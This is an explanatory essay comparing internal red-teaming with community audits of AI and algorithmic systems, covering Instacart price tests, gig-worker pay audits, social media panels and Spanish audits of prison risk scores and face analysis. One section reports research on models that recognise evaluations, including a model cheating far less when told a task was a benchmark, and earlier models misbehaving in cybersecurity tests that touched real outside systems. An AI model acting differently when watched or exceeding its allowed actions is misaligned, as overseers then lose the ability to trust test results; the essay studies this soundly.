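The audit would also come late. A red-teamer told Ren and colleagues about a user survey that found older people were unlikely to trust AI weather or disaster alerts again after receiving false information from one. If disabled claimants react the same way, some will avoid the chatbot even after the vendor corrects it.

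### The case for internal work

Internal testers can prevent harm that a community audit could only document, by recommending that the company hold back a model, restrict who gets it or change how it behaves. In tests of two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It dealt with this largely by changing its own chat service's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. A vendor that builds a benefits chatbot on the same model writes a separate system prompt, so the fix would not automatically reach claimants who use the chatbot.

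Internal testers can also use confidential access to the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states searched each test transcript for evidence of why the model made its choices. An outside group that sees only the model's answers cannot do this.

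Some subjects are too dangerous for an open test. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon requires expert knowledge and secure conditions, and the testers may have to keep the answers secret. Volunteers running the same test at home could spread the information the safeguards are meant to contain. Tests that involve distress also need care. The company with the therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a user who was helping with the tests showed signs of psychological trouble. But Ren and colleagues found that most companies offered their own red-teamers no formal psychological support.

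The case for internal red-teaming depends largely on whether the company acts on what its testers find. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender. A red team at such a company could do excellent work without making the product safer, and the public would have no way of knowing.

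### The case for outside work

Outside auditors do not need the product to launch on time, so they can publish results the developer would rather not see. But independent auditors can still be biased. A group campaigning against a benefits chatbot, for example, has reasons to find fault with it, so readers should be able to check the group's questions and scoring.

Local knowledge is harder for a company to buy. The claimants in the example know how people in their position ask about work and which wrong answer would frighten them into giving up a job. An affected group may also care about faults that a company's categories leave out. A product manager for a school AI system told Ren and colleagues that the team usually called subtly misleading content "not good" rather than "harmful", though he wanted red-teamers to look for it.

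Even an expert company's pre-release tests can miss serious problems. After its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests that affected real outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic investigated these incidents itself, so they are a stronger argument for gathering evidence from real conditions than for any particular kind of auditor.

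### The dispute over the public's role

People who want the public to help test generative AI disagree about the purpose of that help. Their disagreement resembles one from the 1920s between two Americans, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann thought modern life had become too complex for ordinary citizens to hold an informed opinion on every public question, so he preferred to leave most decisions to experts. Dewey answered that people form a public when they share a problem, and that experts who never hear from them will end up governing for the few. He thought people should be able to judge what the experts' findings meant for their common concerns, though he did not expect everybody to carry out investigations.

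Some people see public feedback in AI testing as a way to improve the product, because a wider range of people will find a wider range of failures. The developer can turn these into test questions, error rates or rules for the model. Others see taking part as a form of democratic oversight, in which people discuss who controls the system, whose interests it serves and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose at all.

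In the benefits example, under the first view, the organisation would send the 50 wrong answers to the vendor, who would correct the chatbot. Under the second, claimants might use the same answers to ask why the agency bought a chatbot instead of hiring more advisers, and might conclude that the agency should withdraw it.

Both views have problems. A company that collects public feedback gets useful data and good publicity, but it may never explain how it used the feedback. Public deliberation takes time and some understanding of the technology, and it does not correct wrong answers. Many people would also rather have a safe service than take part in a panel. A community audit can serve both purposes if the claimants keep their own copy of the evidence, because they can then help the vendor repair the chatbot and still argue for its removal.

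### Between inside and outside

Many testers don't fit neatly into either column of the table. METR's researchers and government testers work outside Anthropic and can disagree with its conclusions, but they can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access. For example, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

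Red-teaming by contracted experts is usually closer to internal red-teaming than to a community audit. Ren and colleagues interviewed two red-teaming contractors, both of whom worked for outside firms yet described pressure from above to let the defenders win. Public red-teaming events and bias bounties (contests that pay people for showing that a system is biased) let outsiders do the testing, but the organiser usually sets the task.

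As with paid crowd workers, whether testing is a community audit or internal red-teaming depends less on who employs the testers than on who chose the questions and who may publish the answers. A disabled claimant is doing internal red-teaming if the vendor pays her to work through a fixed script before launch and makes her sign a confidentiality agreement.

### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often notice that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

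A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting any differently. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which cheema discusses, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for the model's awareness of being in a test. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning the judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

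Other experiments have had differing results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was small and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

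In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. A pre-release test may therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it will be in use.

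None of these researchers studied benefits advice, but their results suggest that evidence from ordinary use is becoming more valuable. When claimants donate conversations they began because they needed an answer, the auditors do not have to guess whether the chatbot would behave the same way outside a test. Scripted audits have less of this advantage, because 200 similar questions in one afternoon may also look like a test. The disability organisation could check for this by resending some of the donated questions word for word. If the chatbot made far fewer mistakes, the organisation would have to find out whether the vendor had updated it or whether it was responding to the test.

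## Audits in which volunteers measure a system together

People can find some patterns in a system's behavior only by recording what it does to each of them and comparing the records. A benefits claimant can show an adviser a chatbot's wrong answer, but a shopper whose app displays $4.79 for a dozen eggs has no evidence of a problem, because that is an ordinary price and the shopper cannot see that someone else's app displays $3.99. Drivers have the same problem with their pay for a trip, as do viewers with the videos a platform recommends to them.

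### The Instacart price tests

In September 2025, three US organisations tried this on Instacart, a grocery-ordering app. They were Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank; Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products; and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. Three years earlier, Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers experiment with prices. The organisations wanted to know whether customers were seeing different prices for the same goods.

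*Same Cart, Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) describes five tests, each covering a single store. Three of the stores were Safeway supermarkets and two were Target stores. Four tests took place over video calls lasting about an hour. The organisers told the volunteers which store to select and helped them fill a basket with the same 18 to 20 items, mostly packaged foods such as crackers and peanut butter. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices, answered a survey about themselves and left without buying anything. For the fifth test, volunteers did the same in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. The organisers had chosen the question, the stores and the shopping list, and the volunteers followed a script.

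Shopping at the same time was the most important part of the design. If one person checks the price of eggs in Seattle on Monday and another checks it in Ohio on Thursday, a difference could come from local rents, a rival's sale or a late delivery. When everyone shops from one store during the same hour, those conditions are the same for all of them. The organisers also avoided differences in delivery distance by having people choose in-store pick-up or, at Target, enter the store's own address. Any remaining difference has to come from how the app treated each shopper, unless the store changed a price during the hour, which could have given an item two prices but was very unlikely to have given it five.

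Of the 437 people who reported prices, 193 sent usable records, 14 of them from the conference room. Some of the others did not want to open an Instacart account, had trouble with the screenshots, or picked the wrong size of cereal box or a different Target. In the usable records, 74% of the items had more than one price. On those items, the highest price exceeded the lowest by an average of 13%, and by as much as 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7%. The eggs at one of the Washington stores had five prices: $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79.

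In *Same Cart Different Price*, a set of slides on the study, Gardner and Gedye (2026) report that shoppers at each store fell into four to eight groups, and that everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If the software had varied each price independently, 15 items with two possible prices each would have allowed 32,768 combinations, and few shoppers would have matched. The software almost certainly gave each shopper a whole set of prices.

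In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of the same price testing at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. Because they checked only two products, they could easily have missed a retailer that was testing the prices of other goods.

### What the differences cost a household

The Seattle basket cost some shoppers $114.34, others $119.85 and others $123.93. The highest total was $9.59, or 8.4%, above the lowest. The gaps at the other four stores, calculated the same way from Groundwork Collaborative's totals, were 7.2%, 6.8%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The five gaps average 6.3%, below the reported 7%, perhaps because the published lists leave out some totals.

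The study's best-known number is a yearly cost of about $1,200. Instacart estimates on its website that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and 7% of that is $1,220. Because the 7% is the gap between the highest and lowest totals, the $1,200 is the difference between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest. The figure also holds only if the household buys all its groceries through Instacart, from stores that run price tests all year.

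The difference for a typical shopper was much smaller. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw a total of $84.43 or $84.81, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average total was about $86, or 2% above the lowest. On $17,424 a year, 2% is about $350.

Even $350 may be too high, because it treats the lowest total as the normal one. Instacart says in *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart* that the tests showed some customers a price slightly above the usual one and others a price slightly below it. If the two balanced out, the average household lost nothing, although some paid more than others. The study could not determine whether they did, because the volunteers did not know what each item had cost before the tests. At the Seattle Safeway, for example, 62% of shoppers saw the highest of four prices for a box of Wheat Thins crackers. That could mean that most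 were overcharged, or that most saw the standard price and the rest got a discount.

Gardner and Gedye list "92% of shoppers paid MORE than lowest price" among the study's main findings, but Groundwork Collaborative gives that figure only for the Seattle store. In Saint Paul, about a quarter of shoppers got the lowest total. Instacart has also overstated its case by accusing the organisers of picking "a single, atypical basket", when they used two shopping lists at five stores. Groundwork Collaborative's later statement, *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), puts the cost more carefully at "as much as $1,200 a year".

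### Whether Instacart used personal data

Many people feared that Instacart was charging them according to their income or habits, a practice known as surveillance pricing. To look for evidence of this, the organisers compared average prices between groups defined by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart. They then ran regressions to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The differences were small and not statistically significant.

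This result fits Instacart's claim that it assigned customers to test groups at random, but does not prove the claim. If prices at the other stores were as spread out as in North Canton, comparing one half of the 193 shoppers with the other would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in average basket price. The comparison could have missed a larger difference that affected only a small minority. The survey also did not cover everything an app may know about its customers, and the organisers did not collect shopping history at the Safeway stores.

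Gardner and Gedye note that patents held by Instacart and Eversight describe using purchase history, household size and income. Instacart told them that the patents used broad language to keep its options open. A patent shows what a company has considered, which gives regulators good reason to ask questions but is weak evidence about the prices in September 2025. Instacart acknowledged to the organisers that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

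Target told the organisers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding its own charge and testing how large that charge should be. Instacart generally says that retailers control their prices, but the volunteers' screenshots led it to admit that no retailer was behind these tests.

The organisers published their findings on 9 December 2025. Eight days later, Godoy reported for Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent Instacart a formal demand for information about Eversight. On 22 December, Instacart's *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* announced that the company was ending all such tests immediately. It said that two families shopping from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing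 Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reported that retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts on customers. The change therefore does not cover everything the volunteers found, which included differences in advertised discounts. In Seattle, every shopper could buy a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but the app showed some of them an "original" price of $5.93 and others $6.69.

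### Delivery workers and a new pay formula

Gig workers, who take individual jobs through an app, have pooled records to check how the app pays them. Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the groceries. In 2020 it introduced a new formula that included factors such as mileage and shopping time, but workers could not see the formula. Shipt said the new pay would be fairer and better matched to effort. Some workers thought their pay had fallen.

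Workers began sending screenshots of their pay histories to organisers, who typed the numbers into a spreadsheet. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the tool that replaced the typing. A worker sent the screenshots by text message, and a program read the figures and texted back a summary. The summary might show that Shipt had used the new formula for 13 of the worker's 26 orders, and what the old formula would have paid. The organisers preferred text messages to a website because many workers did not own a computer. They also helped choose the research questions and edited the program's messages, so this audit gave affected people more say than the Instacart study did.

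Because the old formula was public, Calacci and Pentland could calculate what each order would have earned under it. One worker received $14.00 before the tip for delivering groceries worth $187.55. Under the old formula, the worker would have received 5 + 0.075 × 187.55 = $19.07, which is $5.07 more. A shift toward larger orders could distort a comparison of average pay before and after the change, but not this method, because it compares the two pay amounts for the same order.

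By October 2020 the tool had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The program sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6, so Calacci and Pentland removed records that did not add up. They also removed very large orders and workers with fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Average pay per order was higher under the new formula, yet 41% of the workers had taken a pay cut. Noor reports in *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows* that among those who lost money, the average trip paid 11% less than before.

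In October 2020, workers organised a strike over the change. The campaign's own account, *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, includes a worker's complaint that Shipt had ignored calls for transparent pay and removed critics from groups it controlled.

### Uber drivers and their own records

Screenshots contain only what an app displays. Worker Info Exchange, a UK nonprofit that supports gig workers, gets more data by using drivers' legal right to a copy of their personal data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used copies that 258 Uber drivers had obtained through the nonprofit and agreed to share. The records covered more than 1.5 million UK trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's copy typically contained 40 to 45 files. No number linked a payment to its trip, so the researchers matched them by time.

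Until early 2023, Uber's UK fares depended on time and distance, and the company kept a fixed share, most recently 25%. Under the "dynamic pricing" that followed, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay can change independently. Uber stopped showing drivers the fare and banned them from asking passengers about it, but the fare was in the data that drivers had a legal right to request.

Researchers from Oxford University spent two years working with the nonprofit, partly in its London office, and discussed early charts with 15 drivers, who influenced what the audit measured. Uber counts working time from the moment a driver accepts a job. An employment tribunal had also counted time spent waiting for a job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld this view in 2021. One chart showed hourly pay under both definitions, and the drivers called the line that included waiting "the real line".

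After adjusting for inflation, Binns and colleagues found that average hourly pay including waiting fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14%. On Uber's definition, which excludes waiting, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The difference between the two drops suggests most of the loss came from longer waits. The drivers blamed the longer waits on a wave of new recruits, which could have happened under any pricing system. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers.

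Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this £1.45 drop larger than the one among all drivers, but that drop was £3.14. Presumably only the £3.14 figure is adjusted for inflation.

Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, while its mean share stayed at 25%. For example, if Uber keeps 29% of the fare on three trips and 45% on a fourth, but loses 7% on a fifth because it pays the driver more than the passenger paid, its median share is 29% and its mean share is 25%. Uber took its largest shares from the trips with the highest fares per minute, so a mean that counts every trip equally understates its share of total fares. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%,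 from £8.47 to £11.70. They do not mention adjusting for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase was probably smaller.

Their evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, and scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. But a model trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, when dynamic pricing was well established. The low score for 2023 may come from a change in how Uber recorded trips in 2022, and the researchers know of at least one such change.

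Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false". The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports Uber as saying that its average weekly share had been stable for several years and that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it. A stable average is compatible with the audit's mean of 25%. Uber also calculates its share differently, leaving out passenger discounts and outside fees such as London's congestion charge. The BBC says the nonprofit commissioned the study, which a reader may reasonably see as a conflict of interest, but the researchers have published their code and data for others to check.

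In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) describes a similar tool, which pools drivers' records to estimate Uber's share of fares. Binns and colleagues credit the tool with influencing a Colorado law that requires ride-hailing companies to tell drivers more about a trip before they accept it.

### Panels that recorded their social media feeds

Volunteers began to measure social media in this way several years before the Instacart study. In 2020 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they wished they had not watched. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them sent in 3,362 reports. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the reported videos, but this figure may simply reflect how people find videos, since YouTube had said in 2018 that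 recommendations accounted for over 70% of viewing time. Mozilla also compared rates, which was more informative, and found that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

Mozilla's second study, in 2022, was an experiment using a new version of the extension, which added a button for rejecting a video. For some of the 22,722 participants, pressing it sent YouTube a "dislike" or another of YouTube's own signals, and for a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Dislike" prevented only 12% of these unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. The participants were still volunteers, but Mozilla assigned them to groups at random, so the groups differed only by chance and Mozilla could attribute the results to the signals.

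For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, paid a panel of Americans to use a special browser that recorded what Facebook showed them. It tried to make the panel resemble the national population but had difficulty recruiting some groups, including Trump voters. In January 2021, The Markup reported that Facebook was recommending political groups to panel members after promising Congress it would stop. Facebook blamed technical problems.

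Facebook soon made such work harder. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension, Ad Observer, collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook said that a privacy settlement with the FTC required this, but an FTC official publicly disagreed. That summer the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch shut down a study of Instagram with 1,500 volunteers after what it described as a threat from Facebook, Instagram's owner. In September, The Markup reported that changes to Facebook's code had interfered with Citizen Browser and Ad Observer. Facebook denied intending to block them. Researchers later lost other sources of data when X, formerly Twitter, ended their free access to its data feed in 2023 and Facebook's parent company shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024.

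Companies can also obstruct requests that the law obliges them to answer. Binns and colleagues report that platforms often responded only after regulators received complaints or lawyers got involved. In a 2021 court case, Uber argued that privacy concerns might prevent drivers from getting their full location history. Calacci and Pentland note that drivers could have recorded the same locations on their own phones.

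Researchers in the European Union can now get some of this data from the companies. The largest platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public posts, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide access to public data. Residents can also request their own records and donate them. But a copy of someone's YouTube history leaves out the videos that YouTube recommended and the person ignored, so auditors still need a browser extension or screenshots to record those.

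### What a volunteer sample can establish

Volunteers can prove that a practice exists even if they don't represent the general population. If two shoppers see different prices for the same eggs at the same store and time, Instacart did not give everyone the same price. Consumer Reports' *Grocery Pricing*, the sign-up page for the tests, told volunteers that AI pricing tools might charge them different amounts. This probably attracted people who were already suspicious, but their suspicion could not affect the prices they saw.

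Finding nothing is less conclusive, as with the red team's 20 questions to the benefits chatbot. If 8% of customers see a particular price, a test with 14 shoppers has about a 31% chance of missing it.

Data from volunteers is much less reliable for estimating how common a practice is. Calacci and Pentland found that 41% of the Shipt workers in their sample had lost pay. If workers who had lost pay were twice as likely to send in screenshots as those who had not, the true share would be about 26%. The 41% figure could also be too low, since workers who lost the most may have left Shipt before the tool existed. A larger sample would not correct either error.

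Binns and colleagues compared the drivers in their sample with official figures for the private hire trade and found a similar share of men and a somewhat younger group. This check is useful, but the main concern is that drivers who sign up with an organisation that fights Uber in court may have had worse experiences than other drivers of the same age. Following the same 114 drivers across both years reduces this problem, because each driver serves as their own baseline, but it excludes everyone who quit.

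Lost records add further uncertainty. If 39 of the 193 usable Instacart submissions, or 20%, had contained the lowest price, the true share among all 437 people could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the other 244 saw that price, to 65%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, because the price a person saw has little to do with whether their screenshot was blurred. Uber's missing data is a bigger problem. The fare information in drivers' records became unusable in February 2022 and returned only with dynamic pricing a year later, so the audit has no figures for Uber's share in the year just before dynamic pricing began.

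A system may also change while volunteers are measuring it. If 10% of a platform's recommendations are harmful until an update reduces the rate to 4%, a study that collects half its data before the update and half after will report 7%, a rate the platform never had. Auditors can avoid this by dating every record and analysing the two periods separately.

Only the company has complete records. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers the tests had affected. A regulator can demand such information. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Uber, to explain how they set individual prices and, if they use gig workers, those workers' pay (FTC, 2026). *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James,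 2026) reports that the orders are part of a general study and do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days to reply, so the first answers are due in mid-December.

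## Case reports from prisons, insurance, transport and welfare

Shoppers and drivers can pool their records because an app shows each of them a price or a payment. Auditors of prison and welfare systems depend more on organisations that already know the people affected, because prisoners may never see the scores that estimate their risk of reoffending, and welfare applicants may not know that software has singled them out.

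The Eticas Foundation has worked with community organisations in Spain on audits concerning prisoners, people with Down syndrome and Roma neighbourhoods. It also promotes the method, so its descriptions of its own audits need checking. mySociety (2025), a British charity, promised "real impact" in its advertisement for a conference talk on audits with the company Eticas.ai. On the foundation's website, Galdon-Clavell and colleagues call seven published audits community-led. One is the TikTok study, which relied on fake accounts that the auditors had trained.

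### Risk scores in Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used the risk assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009. It was first meant for prisoners such as murderers and sex offenders, but Euronews (2024) reports that it now covers the general prison population. The tool estimates the risk that a prisoner will self-harm, attack someone in prison, escape or fail to return from leave, or commit another crime. It uses information about past violence and misconduct, as well as money, work, family support, addiction, education and childhood. According to El Periódico's *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir* (2021), RisCanvi always takes into account age, gender, nationality, and whether the prisoner is convicted or awaiting trial.

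A judge considering parole typically receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions. Professionals make the final decision, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says their evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases.

Eticas audited RisCanvi with Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' civil and political rights, and published the results in June 2024. Irídia identified people to interview, built trust with them and conducted the interviews. The interviewees included prisoners as well as psychologists, social educators and others who worked in or around the prisons. The prisoners contributed their experiences, but Galdon-Clavell and colleagues do not say that they chose the questions or judged the results.

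The audit's most useful finding, from its interviews, was that the prisoners whose lives the scores affected knew the least about them and were poorly placed to challenge them. Prison workers said they did not know how RisCanvi worked and did not feel able to contradict it. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, a summary of the audit, adds that staff change RisCanvi's results in fewer than 5% of cases. Staff might leave a result alone because they agree with it, but together with the workers' statements, the low rate suggests that at least some of them were deferring to the software.

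The statistical half of the audit is weaker. Eticas had little information about how RisCanvi had scored people or what those people did afterwards, so it used public data on prisoners and reoffending as a proxy and compared them with RisCanvi's risk factors. According to the foundation's 2026 guide, the results for 7,713 prisoners were close to random.

With 7,713 people, chance would move a measured percentage by only about one point either way. The more important question is whether the data measure RisCanvi at all. If an auditor compares a released prisoner who reoffended with one who did not, a worthless score will be higher for the reoffender 50% of the time. Suppose RisCanvi gets 70% of such pairs right, but the auditor can only approximate its scores from public data. If the approximate scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones, they will get about 60% of pairs right. With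 a correlation of 0.3, they will get about 56%, which is close to chance even though the real tool did much better. These figures assume that the scores follow a normal curve and that the errors in the approximation are random.

The scores can also change the outcomes. A prisoner with a high score may stay in prison and so have no chance to reoffend outside, or may receive treatment that works. Either would make an accurate warning look like a false alarm.

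Proxy data can show whether the published risk factors correlate with reoffending among prisoners in general. They can also show that the public has no good evidence that RisCanvi works, which is a reason to demand the real records. They can't establish its error rate or prove that it treats one group worse than another. Eticas has acknowledged to Computer Weekly that an outside audit "raises flags" and may lack some of the necessary information.

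The Catalan government had already commissioned an external audit in 2023. The Departament de Justícia's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (January 2024), also known as the *Informe Tiresias*, covers five kinds of risk and gives error rates by type of offence. An auditor can calculate these rates only from individual scores and outcomes. In the full version of the assessment, prisoners convicted of property crimes had a higher rate of false alarms. In the shorter screening version, the algorithm more often missed the risk of self-harm among prisoners convicted of public-health offences, a category that in Spain includes drug dealing.

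The Justice Department told Ara, a Catalan newspaper, that this audit had found "a robust predictive capacity", comparable to that of similar tools abroad. This finding and Eticas's could both be right, because a tool can predict much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 released prisoners, 100 go on to commit a violent crime. A tool that flags 70% of those 100 and 30% of the other 900 would flag 340 people, of whom 270, or 79%, would commit no violent crime.

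Both auditors had reasons to favour their own conclusion. The government was paying for a review of its own tool, and Eticas's founder, Gemma Galdon-Clavell, was already criticising RisCanvi in 2021, when she warned in El Periódico of the danger of overestimating the risk from prisoners who usually come from disadvantaged groups. Eticas's supporters have also overstated how new its audit was. Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* says nobody had scrutinised RisCanvi before Eticas, but the government's audit came out about five months earlier. Eticas can still reasonably claim the first audit conducted without the authorities' cooperation. Its interviews also produced evidence about whether prisoners know they have a score, which a table of error rates does not show.

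### A life-insurance price from a face

Zurich Insurance Group's Azul tool estimated the price of life insurance from a customer's face. According to Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023), the customer sat in front of a webcam for about five minutes while the software estimated their age, their body mass index and whether they smoked. The customer then confirmed these estimates and received an indicative price.

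Eticas wanted to know how Azul would treat people with Down syndrome. Cedown Jerez, a Spanish organisation that supports them, recruited 20 participants through its contacts, 12 men and 8 women. Eticas compared them with 20 people without the condition. All 40 were aged 19 to 32. The participants followed a fixed set of steps. To prepare for the audit, Eticas had interviewed four experts: a data engineer trained in social psychology, an anti-discrimination activist, a prosecutor responsible for protecting disabled people and a member of a European Commission expert group.

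Azul misjudged the ages of people with Down syndrome by 7.19 years on average, compared with 4.45 years for the others. (Eticas prints these figures as percentages but explains that they are years.)

The 2026 guide highlights that Azul mistook women with Down syndrome for young children. The original report supports this with two cases. Azul estimated that a woman of 24 was 8 years old and that a woman of 23 was 5. These cases show that the tool could fail badly, but they are too few to show how often it did. Even if the eight women had been a random sample, two such errors would fit a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 65%. The two women also have a large effect on the average error, which is about 6.1 years for the other 18 people with Down syndrome.

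Some of the report's other figures cannot be right. The report gives the range of errors for people with Down syndrome as 14 years too low to 21 years too high. But Azul's estimate of 5 for a woman of 23 was 18 years too low. An estimate 21 years too high is impossible, because the youngest participant was 19 and Azul's highest estimate in this group was 39. Eticas may have swapped the plus and minus signs, which would explain both contradictions but also cast doubt on the report's conclusion that Azul tended to overestimate the ages of people with Down syndrome.

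The direction of the error matters because older customers generally pay more for life insurance. Eticas warns that Azul's mistakes could inflate premiums. It told participants to save the page showing their price, but its findings compare only the estimates of age and BMI. If customers could correct a wrong estimate when Azul asked them to confirm it, the effect on price may have been small.

The BMI results have similar problems. Azul's average error was 3.8 points for people with Down syndrome and 3.0 for the others, a modest difference between two groups of 20. Eticas says that Azul tended to overestimate BMI in the first group, but in one of its examples Azul underestimated a man's BMI, putting it at 30.4 when it was 37.9.

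Eticas also tested DeepFace, an open-source program for analysing faces, on photographs. It reports that the program identified gender correctly for 71.7% of people with Down syndrome and 97.4% of people without it. The second figure is doubtful because Eticas also reports that DeepFace identified only 80% of the women without Down syndrome as women. Both figures can be correct only if women made up no more than about 13% of the people without Down syndrome. Eticas may have mistakenly used the program's general accuracy, which the report gives elsewhere as 97.44%. DeepFace identified 43.3% of the women with Down syndrome as women, which is still far below 80%. But the comparison photographs were of well-known people, and DeepFace's developers had trained it largely on celebrities, which may have made those faces easier to classify.

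The audit gives good reason to suspect that face analysis works worse for people with Down syndrome, but it does not show that Zurich charged them more. Its chapter on Azul includes no reply from the company.

### Rides to Roma settlements

Uber, Bolt and similar apps use software to predict demand, set fares and match passengers with drivers. The software learns from past trips in each small area. If few people have ordered rides from a neighbourhood, the app may send fewer cars there, which then keeps orders low. Eticas set out to test whether Roma neighbourhoods in Spain get worse service or different prices as a result.

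The auditors first needed to know where those neighbourhoods were. Many Roma families live in informal settlements at the edges of cities, and Galdon-Clavell and colleagues explain that official records of the locations are lacking, partly because residents have reason to avoid government surveys. The audit therefore depended on Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a long-established organisation that works for equal opportunities for Roma people. The foundation gave Eticas its own data on the locations, and it also knew about residents' housing, households and travel patterns.

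According to the 2026 guide, rides were unavailable 27% of the time. The audit was still unpublished in January 2025, and it does not appear on the foundation's list of published audits, so this claim is much harder to check than the one about Azul. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe the plan but give no results or reply from the companies.

The 27% means little without a comparison to neighbourhoods that are just as far from the city centre and have just as few residents, but no Roma settlement. If the app also had no cars 25% of the time in those neighbourhoods, distance and low demand would explain nearly all of the problem. If the figure there was 5%, the auditors would have strong evidence that Roma areas got worse service.

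Even a large gap could come from drivers rather than software. *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, by Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits, reports an experiment that sent 1,005 ride requests to drivers on a Hungarian carpooling platform and varied whether the passenger appeared to be Roma, disabled or neither. It found widespread discrimination against both minorities. Carpool drivers choose their passengers more directly than Uber drivers do, but an Uber driver can still turn down a job after seeing where it starts. Auditors could partly separate the two causes by recording whether the app offered no car or a driver cancelled after accepting.

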